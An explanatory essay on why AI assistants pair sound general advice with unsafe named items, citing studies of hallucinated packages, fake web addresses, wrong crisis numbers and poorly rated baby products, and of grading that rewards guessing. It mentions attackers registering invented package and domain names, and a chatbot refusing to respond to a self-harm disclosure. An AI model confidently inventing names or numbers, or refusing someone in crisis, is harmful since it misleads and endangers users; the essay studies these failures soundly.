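# When sound general advice from an AI names something unsafe

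## What does it mean for advice to be right in general and unsafe in a particular case?

Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT what to buy, whom to call and which software to install. Some of their advice is sound in general but goes wrong when it names something specific. For instance, a child travels more safely in a car seat that has passed a crash test. But in *AI told us to buy these 8 products*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, Morgan asked the free version of ChatGPT for five seats under £300. One of the five had passed the legal test but done badly in Which?'s own, harsher frontal crash test.

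An answer of this sort contains a general recommendation and a named item. The general recommendation is advice to use, do or buy a certain kind of thing without specifying which one, such as getting a crash-tested seat, calling a crisis line or using a maintained software library. The named item is the particular product, phone number, web address, service or package (reusable software that a developer installs by name from a public registry) that the assistant gives as an example of that kind. Either part can be right while the other is wrong. For example, someone can know why crisis lines help people without knowing whether a particular phone number reaches one.

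Aristotle made much the same distinction in *Nicomachean Ethics*. He wrote that a person deciding what to do may err "about the universal or about the particular". The person may not know that all water that weighs heavy is bad, or may not know that the water in this cup weighs heavy. In his better-known example, a man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to produce health than a man who knows that chicken is wholesome. Aristotle also saw why an adviser can't give only general advice. A patient told to take whatever medicines the medical art prescribes has heard something true but still doesn't know which ones to take.

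Spelled out for an assistant's advice, a person who acts on it relies on three things being true. For the crisis line they are:

1. People in acute distress generally do well to call a crisis line.
2. This number reaches a crisis line that will take the call.
3. Nothing about this caller's situation makes calling dangerous.

Aristotle's two errors correspond to the first and second lines. The third is also a particular fact, but it is about the person rather than the thing the assistant named. It needs separate treatment because the remedy is different.

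### How the particular case goes wrong

The named item may not exist. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, warns that directing a user to a closed or nonexistent helpline can deepen distress and erode trust. With software the result is often milder. A developer who tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error message. But if someone has since registered the name, the developer installs whatever that person uploaded.

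That last possibility is close to the impostor, an item that exists but belongs to someone other than the user supposes. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test by the company Podqi in which ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the search assistant Perplexity showed shoppers websites that posed as real retailers or used the names of retailers that had closed. An impostor is harder to notice than a dead phone line because the page loads and the checkout works. Some answers in the test mentioned a risky site to warn the shopper away from it. Such a site isn't a named item in the sense used here, because the assistant didn't offer it as an example of the kind of thing it recommended.

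A defective item is real and is what it appears to be, but it does its job badly. The car seat is an example, though whether it counts as unsafe depends on the measure used. It was legal to sell, and a parent who knew only that it had passed the regulatory test would have had no reason to worry. Which? tests seats at higher speeds and forces than the legal standard requires, and it issued a safety alert based on its results. Someone who thinks the legal standard is good enough could fairly say that ChatGPT made no mistake. But a parent who asks for a recommendation presumably wants a seat that protects the child well in a serious crash, and by that measure the suggestion was poor.

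Other items were once fine, or are fine somewhere else. ChatGPT also suggested a phone to Morgan that would have been a reasonable pick a few years earlier, but its guaranteed security updates had already ended. In a study that Scienceline describes, chatbots that urged a suicidal user to seek emergency care often began by giving phone numbers for services in a different country, though those numbers may well have worked for people who lived there.

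The exceptional user is someone whose situation makes advice that suits most people unsafe for them. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, by computer security researchers and their collaborators, takes its main example from domestic abuse in which the abuser uses phones, accounts or trackers against a partner. Most people lose nothing by changing a password or deleting a tracking app they don't recognise. But if an abuser controls the phone, the same step can reveal a plan to leave, provoke retaliation or destroy evidence. The researchers write, "The answer can be right, but unsafe." In such cases, the assistant may have described the app or account setting accurately, and choosing a better one would not help.

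That suggests a test for telling a bad item from an exceptional user. The item is bad if replacing it with another of the same kind would make the advice safe, and the user is exceptional if nothing of that kind would be safe for them. The foreign emergency number is therefore a bad item, even though the problem depends on where the user lives, because a local number would fix it.

The test depends on how broadly one describes the kind of thing recommended. Suppose an assistant recommends ibuprofen to someone with a stomach ulcer. If the general recommendation was "take a painkiller", the named item was the problem, because paracetamol would probably have been fine. If it was "take an anti-inflammatory", the person is an exceptional user, because the other common ones carry a similar risk. There may be no deep fact about which description is correct, but the choice matters in practice. An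 assistant can fix a bad item by looking up a better one, but it can usually discover an exceptional user only by asking about the person or noticing what they have already disclosed.

Two other things can look like these failures. One is advice that is wrong in general, such as putting butter on a burn, which would be wrong with any butter and for almost any patient. Assistants give advice like this too; the NYU researchers list stale guidance and product marketing among the things that models reproduce. The other is bad luck. A family can buy the best car seat on the market, fit it properly and still have a crash that no seat could have made survivable. Nothing was wrong with the rule, the seat or the family's situation, and the same choice would still be right.

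Unsafe advice can also turn out well by luck. Aristotle noted that a person can arrive at the right action by a false step in reasoning, and he denied that this counts as deliberating well. Most families who buy a weak car seat will never have a serious crash, so the seat will serve them well, but it was still unsafe when they bought it. The NYU researchers propose judging advice by the question "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" This is best read as a question about what would tend to happen to people in that user's position, and one person's outcome is only weak evidence of that.

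### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an assistant gives each of 1,000 people a general recommendation and a named item, and they all act on it. In this invented example, the general advice is right for 98% of them, and the named item is safe for 95% of those people.

The general advice then fails 20 people, either because the rule is wrong or because they are exceptions to it. Of the remaining 980, five per cent, or 49 people, get an unsafe item. For the other 931, the general advice is right and the item is safe.

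Let *g* be the chance that the general advice is right for the person, and *s* the chance that the named item is safe when the general advice is right. The probability that the advice is right and the item is safe is *gs*, here 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. The share of all failures in which the general advice is right but the item is unsafe is *g*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *gs*), here 49 of 69, or about 71%.

Readers can often judge the general advice but not the specific item it names, since people tend to ask for a name when they don't have one. They feel reassured because "call a crisis line" or "buy a crash-tested seat" agrees with common sense. If they extend that reassurance to the whole answer, they will put the risk at about 2% when it is really 6.9%.

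Judging the general advice more carefully does not help much. A reader who judged it perfectly would decline to act in all 20 cases where it is wrong, but would still accept all 49 bad items. The risk in the other 980 cases would still be 5%, and the reader would have no reason left to suspect any of them. Real readers will do worse, because people can agree that a rule is sound without noticing that they are exceptions to it.

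The conclusion depends on the numbers. If the general advice were right only 90% of the time and the items were safe 99% of the time, the advice would fail 100 people and the items would fail 9, and a reader with good general judgement could avoid most of the harm. The worry applies to assistants whose general advice is more reliable than the specific items they name, and whether real assistants are like that is an empirical question. The count also treats every failure as equal, although a shop that steals card details does much more harm than a phone number that doesn't connect.

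A list is more likely than a single item to include something unsafe. If an assistant names five items, each with an independent 95% chance of being safe, the probability that at least one is unsafe is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A person who picks one at random still faces a 5% risk. If that person can't tell which items are safe, the safe ones help only by making a safe pick more likely.

### Where the name comes from

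A language model writes an AI assistant's answers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains how such a model is trained. The model gets a very large amount of text and tasks such as completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Training slightly adjusts the numbers that make up the model, called weights, to improve its predictions. Its early completions are largely random, but after millions of sentences they are much better.

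The model uses those weights to predict a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Often several words would fit (she might have turned "right", "around" or "back"), so the choice is partly random, and the same question can produce different answers. OpenAI says the model keeps no copies of the text it trained on. So when it works without a search, it has no telephone directory or product database to consult, and it predicts a helpline number the same way it predicts the kind sentence before it.

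A hallucination is a fluent, plausible but false output of a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with questions about Kalai. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only "if you know". It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title that was believable for a computer scientist but wrong. Such errors are hard to notice because their form is right. Each birthday was a real calendar date, and an invented helpline can likewise have a plausible name and the correct number of digits.

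Many assistants can also search the web while they answer. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, describes how this works for Claude. The model decides from the user's request whether to search. If it does, Anthropic's system runs the search and passes the results to the model, sometimes over several rounds, and the model then writes an answer with citations. According to the documentation, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, including facts about specific products and organisations, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge.

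Two-part advice falls on both sides of that division. The benefit of calling a crisis line is stable knowledge, but the number can change. A message about feeling hopeless doesn't look much like a request for current information, so a model might answer entirely from its weights, including the number.

ChatGPT's search is broadly similar. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the assistant may start a search automatically, that it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more narrower queries, and that it may estimate the user's location from their internet address. A VPN, which routes traffic through another place, can make that estimate wrong, so local results may be for the wrong area. OpenAI also warns that search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect", and tells users to open the source and check its date.

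A search gives the model something to read before it names an item, which should make pure invention less likely. It doesn't remove hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis of errors also applies to models that search. Searching also exposes the answer to whatever is on the web. If a model finds a convincing fake shop and passes on its address, the shopper loses money even though the model invented nothing. The weak car seat and the unsupported phone were real products too, so a model that never hallucinated could still name bad items like these.

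Search helps less when the user's situation is an exception to the general advice. ChatGPT may draw on saved memories when it rewrites a query. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants and gets suitable results. This works because the user had mentioned being vegan. A person whose partner reads their messages may never have told the assistant about this, and may have good reason not to type it.

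## How often do assistants name something wrong or dangerous?

The worked example above assumed that 5% of named items were unsafe. The real rate depends heavily on the kind of item. The best measurements are of software packages, because a program can look up thousands of names in a public registry in a few hours. Crisis lines take more work to check, and car seats require laboratory testing, so there is much less evidence on them.

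### Software packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models on programming tasks in Python and JavaScript, producing 576,000 code samples. About half the tasks were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask one another for help. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

It is hard to tell which packages a piece of code needs. Programs load outside code with import statements, but these name modules, and a module can have a different name from the package that contains it. The researchers therefore collected package names in three other ways. They extracted explicit install commands, which appeared in about 7% of the output. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code required, then showed it the original task and asked which packages the task would need.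 Finally, they checked every name against lists from PyPI, the Python registry, and npm, the JavaScript one.

Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 were not on the lists. Open models, which anyone can download, invented 21.7% of the packages they named, and commercial models invented 5.2%. The commercial group included only three models, all from OpenAI, of which GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59%. The true rates could be somewhat higher, because any invented name that an attacker had already registered would have been on the lists and the researchers would have counted it as real.

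The invented package names often recurred. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. So a developer who asks again and gets the same answer has learned little about whether the package exists.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five newer models in late April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In the November 2026 version of the study, Churilov checked the names against the live registries with two separate lookups per registry, then repeated the lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if every lookup failed to find it. A name that someone registered after the model wrote it still counted as invented. Churilov also excluded correct import statements whose module name differed from the package name,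 where a standard list of such mismatches could identify them.

| Model | Share of package names that were invented | Share of answers with an invented name | Share of Python answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 4.68% |
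| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.85% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per package name but the best rate per answer. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the tasks, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. The rate per answer is closer to the risk a developer takes by asking one question, but a model can lower it by not answering. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at a minimal reasoning setting to save money, so its results may not be typical of the model.

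Haiku, the best model in the 2026 group, had almost the same rate (3.63%) as GPT-4 Turbo, the best of 2024 (3.59%). The rates aren't directly comparable, though, because Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages, while Churilov read the names out of import statements and install commands. The tasks had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make them look more reliable than they are. Newer models have come out since April, and Churilov did not test assistants that look packages up as they work.

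Churilov also reports that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared. That finding rests on one strong open model, DeepSeek V3.2, whereas 13 of the 16 models in the 2024 study were open and several were small. Small open models still often invent package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. One small Qwen model produced 100,896 package names, 48,330 of them invented.

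The measured rate depends a good deal on the counting rule. In that study it would have been 32.3% if the researchers had not allowed for modules that come with Python itself. The problem is larger in Rust, a language for writing fast, low-level software. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, extracted 48,494 package names from Rust code written by six models and classed 22.23% as invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of the six at 16.18%, compared with the 4.77% Churilov reported for it, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest at 26.90%.

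Much of this may come from how the names were counted. About 45% of the names counted as invented were real modules that the code referred to as if they were separate packages. Counting those as valid would bring the overall rate down to about 12%. Some of the other common ones, such as "thashset" and "ttcplistener", look like ordinary Rust types with a stray *t* in front, so the extraction software may have misread the code. A wrong name in a Rust source file also doesn't download anything by itself, because the developer has to list the package in a separate file first, so usually the program just won't build.

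A fair estimate is that strong models writing Python or JavaScript invent 4% or 5% of the packages they name. Higher figures mostly come from small models or stricter counting.

Some invented package names appear much more often than others. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names at least once. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names invented, but they account for 42% of the appearances of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). Just over half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a real package. A second assistant may make the same mistake as the first, so asking one is a weaker check than it seems.

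An invented name becomes dangerous if an attacker registers it and uploads malicious code. Churilov measured how often people register such names. The day after Churilov sent a list of the shared names to security staff in confidence, a mistake made it public, and it stayed public for six months. In that time, people registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. The study could have detected only a large effect of publication, so it doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe. The 1% is more useful as an estimate of how often people register invented names.

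Of those 25 packages, one carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one called it a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register such names to keep attackers from using them, so the number of attacks could be anywhere from 1 to 23.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had once hosted malware. This is a different kind of error because these packages had existed. The registries have since removed the malware, so installing one today should produce a harmless placeholder or an error message. A developer who followed the same suggestion before the removal could have installed the malware.

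### Web addresses

The figures for web addresses look much worse but need more interpretation. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Phantom Squatting* in June 2026. The report covers 913 brands in banking, retail, health care and other sectors. The team sent 685,339 prompts to two small, cheap models from 2025, which it does not name, and collected 2.1 million different addresses. Of these, 37.28% led nowhere. Security databases listed 0.61%, or 13,229 addresses, as malicious. Most of those spread malware, and about a sixth were for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or card details).

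These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. To find as many invented addresses as possible, Unit 42 wrote prompts that exploit known weaknesses of language models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise. One prompt asked for the "administrative dashboard" of a postal service's online marketplace. Few customers would ask for that, and the right answer may be that no public address exists. Unit 42 also left out responses in which a model said it didn't know or gave no address, so some of the best answers weren't counted.

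Unit 42's counting method probably also raises the 37% figure, because it counts each different address once, however often a model suggests it. If a model gives a bank's correct home page a thousand times and invents ten login pages once each, ten of the eleven addresses are wrong, but only about 1% of the answers are. The rate for everyday questions could be far below 37%, but Unit 42's figures don't show how far.

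Most of the dead addresses were also of little use to an attacker. About half were nonexistent pages on real websites, and another 39.5% were nonexistent subdomains, such as "billing" in front of an existing domain. An outsider can't normally take over either of these. The remaining 10.8% used an unregistered domain that anyone could buy. That is roughly 87,000 addresses, or about 4% of the total. Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, but 87,000 addresses can't contain that many.

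The two models differed much more in how often they invented addresses than in how often they gave malicious ones. The share of dead addresses was 44.6% for one and 27.5% for the other, while the malicious shares were 0.64% and 0.56%. So a model that makes up fewer addresses won't necessarily send fewer people to malicious ones.

Unit 42 found cases in which someone later registered an invented domain for fraud. On 8 March 2026, its models produced 13 addresses under a domain that resembled a national postal service's online shop. On 31 March, someone registered the domain and put up a fake shop that collected card details. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker found the name through the same language model predictions, but the evidence is thin. The attacker built the site with an AI coding assistant, but that doesn't show where the name came from, and Unit 42 describes no victim who reached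 the site through an assistant.

In another of its cases, a fraudster registered a domain in April 2025 that imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates, and the models produced the same domain 11 months later. This suggests a simpler explanation, that fraudsters and models can arrive at the same name independently because fraudsters look for names a customer would believe and models produce names that sound right for the brand. A user who follows the link is still exposed to the fraud.

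### Crisis lines

When chatbots give out crisis line numbers, the typical error is a real number for the wrong country. Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski published the main study in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, and Wroclaw Medical University summarises it in *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. The researchers tested 24 mental health apps and five general assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They posed as a user in distress, sent each chatbot a series of increasingly serious messages, and rated it adequate, marginal or inadequate, depending on whether and how it intervened.

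According to Scienceline, 23 of the 29 chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of those 23 first gave a phone number for another country. As in the invented example earlier, these 18 got the general recommendation right but named the wrong item.

A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reports that 48.28% of the chatbots in the same study failed entirely to redirect users to emergency services. That can't be right if 23 of the 29 suggested emergency care. The percentage corresponds to 14 chatbots and is more likely the share that the researchers rated inadequate.

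Some of the large assistants did better a few months later. In December 2025, Hart reported a test for the technology site The Verge in *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*. Hart, who is based in London, told a range of chatbots about having thoughts of self-harm and asked for a crisis line number. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave accurate British resources. They also gave suitable numbers for other countries when Hart used a VPN to appear to be there.

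None of the other nine chatbots that Hart describes got it right the first time. Claude, DeepSeek and the companion app Character.AI gave American crisis lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked for a location. Meta AI refused to respond, and when Hart removed the explicit mention of self-harm, it offered resources in Florida. Grok declined to engage but named an international association for suicide prevention. Replika, another companion app, ignored the disclosure and chatted about its own name. Three apps that offer mental health support, Earkick, Therachat and Ash, gave American numbers.

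Claude and Meta AI could both work out Hart's location when asked but didn't use it when it mattered, so lack of information doesn't fully explain these errors. Chatbots that were told Hart was in the UK then gave appropriate resources. Several companies disputed or explained the results. Meta called its refusal a technical glitch that it had since fixed, and Hart got local resources when trying again. Earkick said its web app shows American contacts when it has no location. The company behind Ash said Hart had probably seen an earlier version. A second test produced the American line again, but with a pop-up box of correct local resources.

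Hart was one reporter using one prompt in one city, so the test gives examples of errors but can't show how often they happen. Because a model's answers are partly random, another user might have got a different phone number from the same chatbot on the same day. Other reports describe similar errors. Futurism tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by posing as a person threatening suicide. Rufus often recommended a hotline, but the phone numbers it gave were frequently wrong.

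Larger studies from 2026 don't measure how often assistants name something wrong or dangerous. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 30,000 answers to suicide-related questions from five models in March. They recorded whether each answer addressed the question directly, but did not check whether any phone numbers it gave were correct.

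The researchers tested each model through the company's own chat page and through the programming interface that other companies use to build products. For the riskiest questions, 4.6% of the answers were direct on the chat pages, compared with 24.8% through the programming interface. The same model can therefore behave differently in different products, so Hart's good result for ChatGPT may not hold for a companion app that another company has built on an OpenAI model.

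General behaviour in these conversations seems to be improving. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But a model can learn to urge people to get help without getting better at giving correct phone numbers.

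### Consumer products

For consumer products, the main evidence comes from two consumer organisations that compared assistants' suggestions with their own laboratory results. Both tests are now out of date. One used answers from October 2024, and the other tested the free version of ChatGPT some time after August 2023.

In that second test, run by Which?, ChatGPT suggested the weak car seat. Morgan chose 20 product categories and gave ChatGPT three types of prompt for each, some with a price limit and some asking for a particular feature. Fewer than half of the searches that Which? analysed returned a good set of products. Eight products stood out as bad, but only a few for safety reasons. The others included a dull-sounding soundbar and a printer with expensive ink.

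The most serious case after the car seat was probably a smoke alarm. ChatGPT said the alarms it suggested offered reliable detection and would ensure "safety and peace of mind". In the Which? laboratory, one of them was slow to detect smoke from wood, solvent and plastic fires. Which? had first tested that model 11 years earlier, so the result was not new. The phone without guaranteed security updates is a milder case, since an owner may use one for years without being attacked.

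CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* reports the other test, from Australia. The organisation asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Meta AI for five good products in several household categories. Meta AI suggested a Stokke bassinet and a Kmart portable cot, both of which had failed CHOICE's safety tests. CHOICE had found both mattresses too soft in places, so a baby who rolled face down might suffocate.

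Both makers disagreed with CHOICE's results. Stokke had an accredited outside laboratory retest the mattress, and it passed. Kmart showed CHOICE other laboratories' reports that its products met safety standards. CHOICE stands by its results. It used its own method for bassinets because Australia had no standard for them at the time, and it judged the cot by a voluntary standard that is stricter than the law. Meta only pointed to its disclaimer that the assistant can make mistakes, and OpenAI did not respond.

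As with the car seat, the number of errors depends on which safety standard one uses. Turning these tests into a rate would be a mistake in any case, because Which? and CHOICE published the worst suggestions they found, to warn readers. If each of Morgan's 60 or so prompts asked for five products, ChatGPT named around 300, and Which? does not say how many of the other 292 or so it would have advised against. Which? has also scored AI tools on their answers to consumer questions, from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. Those scores combine qualities such as accuracy, clarity and usefulness, and they apply to the answers rather than to any product.

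### From wrong to harmful

We can't tell much from these error rates alone about how many people get hurt. Churilov's figures allow a rough calculation for packages. On average, 2.66% of the answers contained an invented name, and people registered 1.1% of the invented names within six months. If models keep inventing the same names at the same rate, after those six months about one answer in 3,400 would name a package that someone had since registered.

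Only one of the 25 registered packages is known to have carried malware. If it was the only one, the figure falls to about one answer in 86,000. If the 22 packages that Churilov did not inspect were all malicious too, it is about one in 3,700. The developer would still have to install the package. In nearly all other cases, an invented name wastes a few minutes and produces an error message. But a small risk per answer can still produce many victims if enough people ask, and a single installation can let an attacker into a company's systems.

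A wrong crisis number can do harm without an attacker. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford, told Hart that people in acute distress may be unable to work around a bad answer, and may give up or take it as a sign that things are hopeless. Her expectation is reasonable, but none of these studies tracked what happened to callers. Some will have looked up a local number, and others may have stopped there. The harm from an unsafe car seat depends on a crash, which most families never have.

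Ranking the four kinds of item by how often assistants get them wrong would be a mistake. Invented packages are the best-documented error but are usually harmless. A crisis number from another country could do much more damage each time, and the evidence for how often assistants give one comes from a study of 29 chatbots and a few journalists' tests.

None of these studies measures injuries or losses per recommendation. To do that, researchers would need to know how many people followed the advice, what happened to them, and what they would have done without it. A parent who doesn't ask ChatGPT may buy the same car seat after reading a shop's website, and a developer may mistype a package name without using an assistant. A person in crisis might have found the right number through a search engine, or might not have looked for one.

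## Why are models less reliable on particular names than on general advice?

A chatbot can correctly urge a suicidal user to seek emergency care and then give a foreign phone number. Language models tend to do better at working out what someone in crisis needs than at giving the right number, although most people would find copying a number from a directory easier. This is partly because of how models learn and how developers grade them. Facts also change after training, and some people plant false information where assistants will find it.

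### Rare facts

Thousands of web pages, leaflets and textbooks advise people in distress to call a crisis line. The wording varies but the advice is the same, so a model could put it together from related texts even if the exact sentence wasn't in its training data. The advice can also be reworded without harm, since "ring a helpline" is as good as "call a crisis line". But a model can't work out a phone number from a service's name or purpose, and a number with one wrong digit is as useless as a random one.

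Kalai and colleagues formalized this contrast as a theorem in 2025, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues restated it in *Nature* in 2026, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The theorem applies to a model that has been pretrained to predict text but not yet trained to be helpful or cautious.

Any language model can be used to test whether an answer is valid, by checking whether the model gives the answer a high enough probability. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the error rate of that test. So a model will produce many false answers where no test could tell true answers from false ones. Correct spellings are easy to tell from wrong ones because they follow patterns, while birthdays follow none, and each person has 364 wrong dates to one right one.

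For facts like birthdays, the theorem puts the hallucination rate at no less than about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. It relies on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
- Each question has one correct answer, with one way to write it. That answer is equally likely to be any of the possible ones, and the answers to other questions give no clue to it.
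- People ask about things as often as the training text mentions them.
- The model is calibrated in a weak sense: the total probability it puts on its more confident answers matches how often those answers occur in real text.

Suppose the training text gives organisations' phone numbers 100 million times, and in 20 million of those cases the number appears nowhere else. Even if a model memorised all of these once-seen numbers, their 20% share would still indicate how much the model never saw. If you picked one of the 100 million mentions at random, there would be a 20% chance that its number appeared in none of the others. The next mention, in text the model hasn't read, should be much like a randomly chosen one, so it too has about a 20% chance of giving an unfamiliar number. This way of estimating the unseen from the once-seen goes back to Alan Turing.

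If users ask in the same proportions, about a fifth of their questions will concern phone numbers that the model has never seen. Even if it remembers every number it did see, it still has to make up the rest, and a made-up number is almost certainly wrong because there are millions of possible ones. A pretrained model doesn't usually say "I don't know" here because the text it imitates doesn't. For example, a web page that begins "To reach us, call" goes on to give a number.

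The full bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of once-seen facts, *E* the number of possible wrong answers, *N* the number of training examples and *δ* the model's departure from calibration. With *s* = 0.2 and *N* = 100 million, the third term is about 0.015, and the second is negligible for phone numbers. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 18.5% of the numbers wrong. With only a million mentions the third term grows to 0.118, and the guaranteed rate falls to about 8%.

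In controlled simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that hallucination rose roughly linearly, from about zero, with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. The *δ* term allows for this because a model can get below the bound by departing from the statistics of its training text, as it would if it declined to answer.

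The pattern also appears in commercial models. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. They used citations as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training text, after checking that highly cited papers appear more often in two large open collections of such text. The error rate, which counts both invented and missing authors, was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. The researchers asked for a list of names with no explanation, which left the models little room to express doubt.

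That study also complicates the theory. A multiple-choice version of the test suggested that the models had often stored the authors' names but could not retrieve them, whereas the errors in the theorem come from facts the model never saw. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty, which is that models are notorious for inventing references even though books and articles are mentioned many times, on CVs, journal sites and personal pages. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

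There is some evidence against the link with rarity. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often models invent the codes that medical databases assign to concepts and how common those concepts were in the paper's own dataset. But a concept that is rare in that dataset may be common on the web, so this is a weak test of an argument about training data.

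Package names fit the theory less well than phone numbers because they aren't arbitrary. Many combine ordinary technical words, so a model can put such words together into a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. That would help explain why five models from four companies all invented the same 104 names. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models handle nonexistent concepts, found that models treat them much like rare ones. A model may therefore have little basis for distinguishing a package it saw once from one that doesn't exist.

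The same argument applies to facts about an item as well as its name. A car seat's name may appear on hundreds of shop pages, while its score in a particular laboratory's crash test appears on one. A model can then name a real seat without having learned the score that should have ruled it out.

### The reward for guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce false answers. A model could learn to leave out a number it is unsure of, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this.

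Most of the popular tests they reviewed give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing and zero by declining, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where *p* is 1/365.

Penalizing wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. If it has a 60% chance of giving the right helpline number, a guess is worth 0.6 points under ordinary scoring, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3, with the penalty. The right penalty depends on the harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues note that a false capacity limit for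 a lift is worse than a made-up expansion of an acronym, and a wrong crisis number is presumably also among the more harmful mistakes.

General advice rarely raises this problem. A model is very likely to be right that people in crisis should seek help, so it would say so under any sensible penalty for wrong answers.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how counting only right answers can favour the less careful model. According to Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. By that measure o4-mini ranks higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

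In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered the same question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but right answers fell from 71% to 61%. The other three also made fewer errors and scored lower on accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave the safeguard out. When the researchers told the models that they would lose 3 or 9 points for each error, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

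The comparisons show that the scores favour guessing, but they don't prove that scoring made the models guess. OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The claim is that developers choose data and methods that raise scores, which is plausible. Advice also differs from a quiz, because a grader who reads a whole reply may prefer "call a crisis line" with a number to the same advice without one, unless the grader checks the number. Kalai and colleagues suspect a related problem in WildBench, a test in which a language model grades conversational answers. Its rubric may rate "I don't know" below a fair-looking answer that contains hallucinations.

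### Items that change after training

A named item can also be right when the model learns it but wrong by the time someone uses it. If a helpline closes after fifteen years, hundreds of pages may give its number, and many will stay online for years, while only a few may mention the closure. A model trained before the closure has no information about it. The training data of a later model may include the old number hundreds of times and the announcement once. Similarly, favourable reviews of a cot can stay online longer than the notice that withdrew it from sale. The general advice to call a crisis line or buy a safety-tested cot remains sound.

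So repetition, which protects a model against errors on rare facts, can make this kind of error worse. The theorem assumes error-free training text, so outdated items add to whatever error rate it predicts. They also accumulate. If 5% of the numbers in some category change each year, after two years 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, of those a model learned are out of date.

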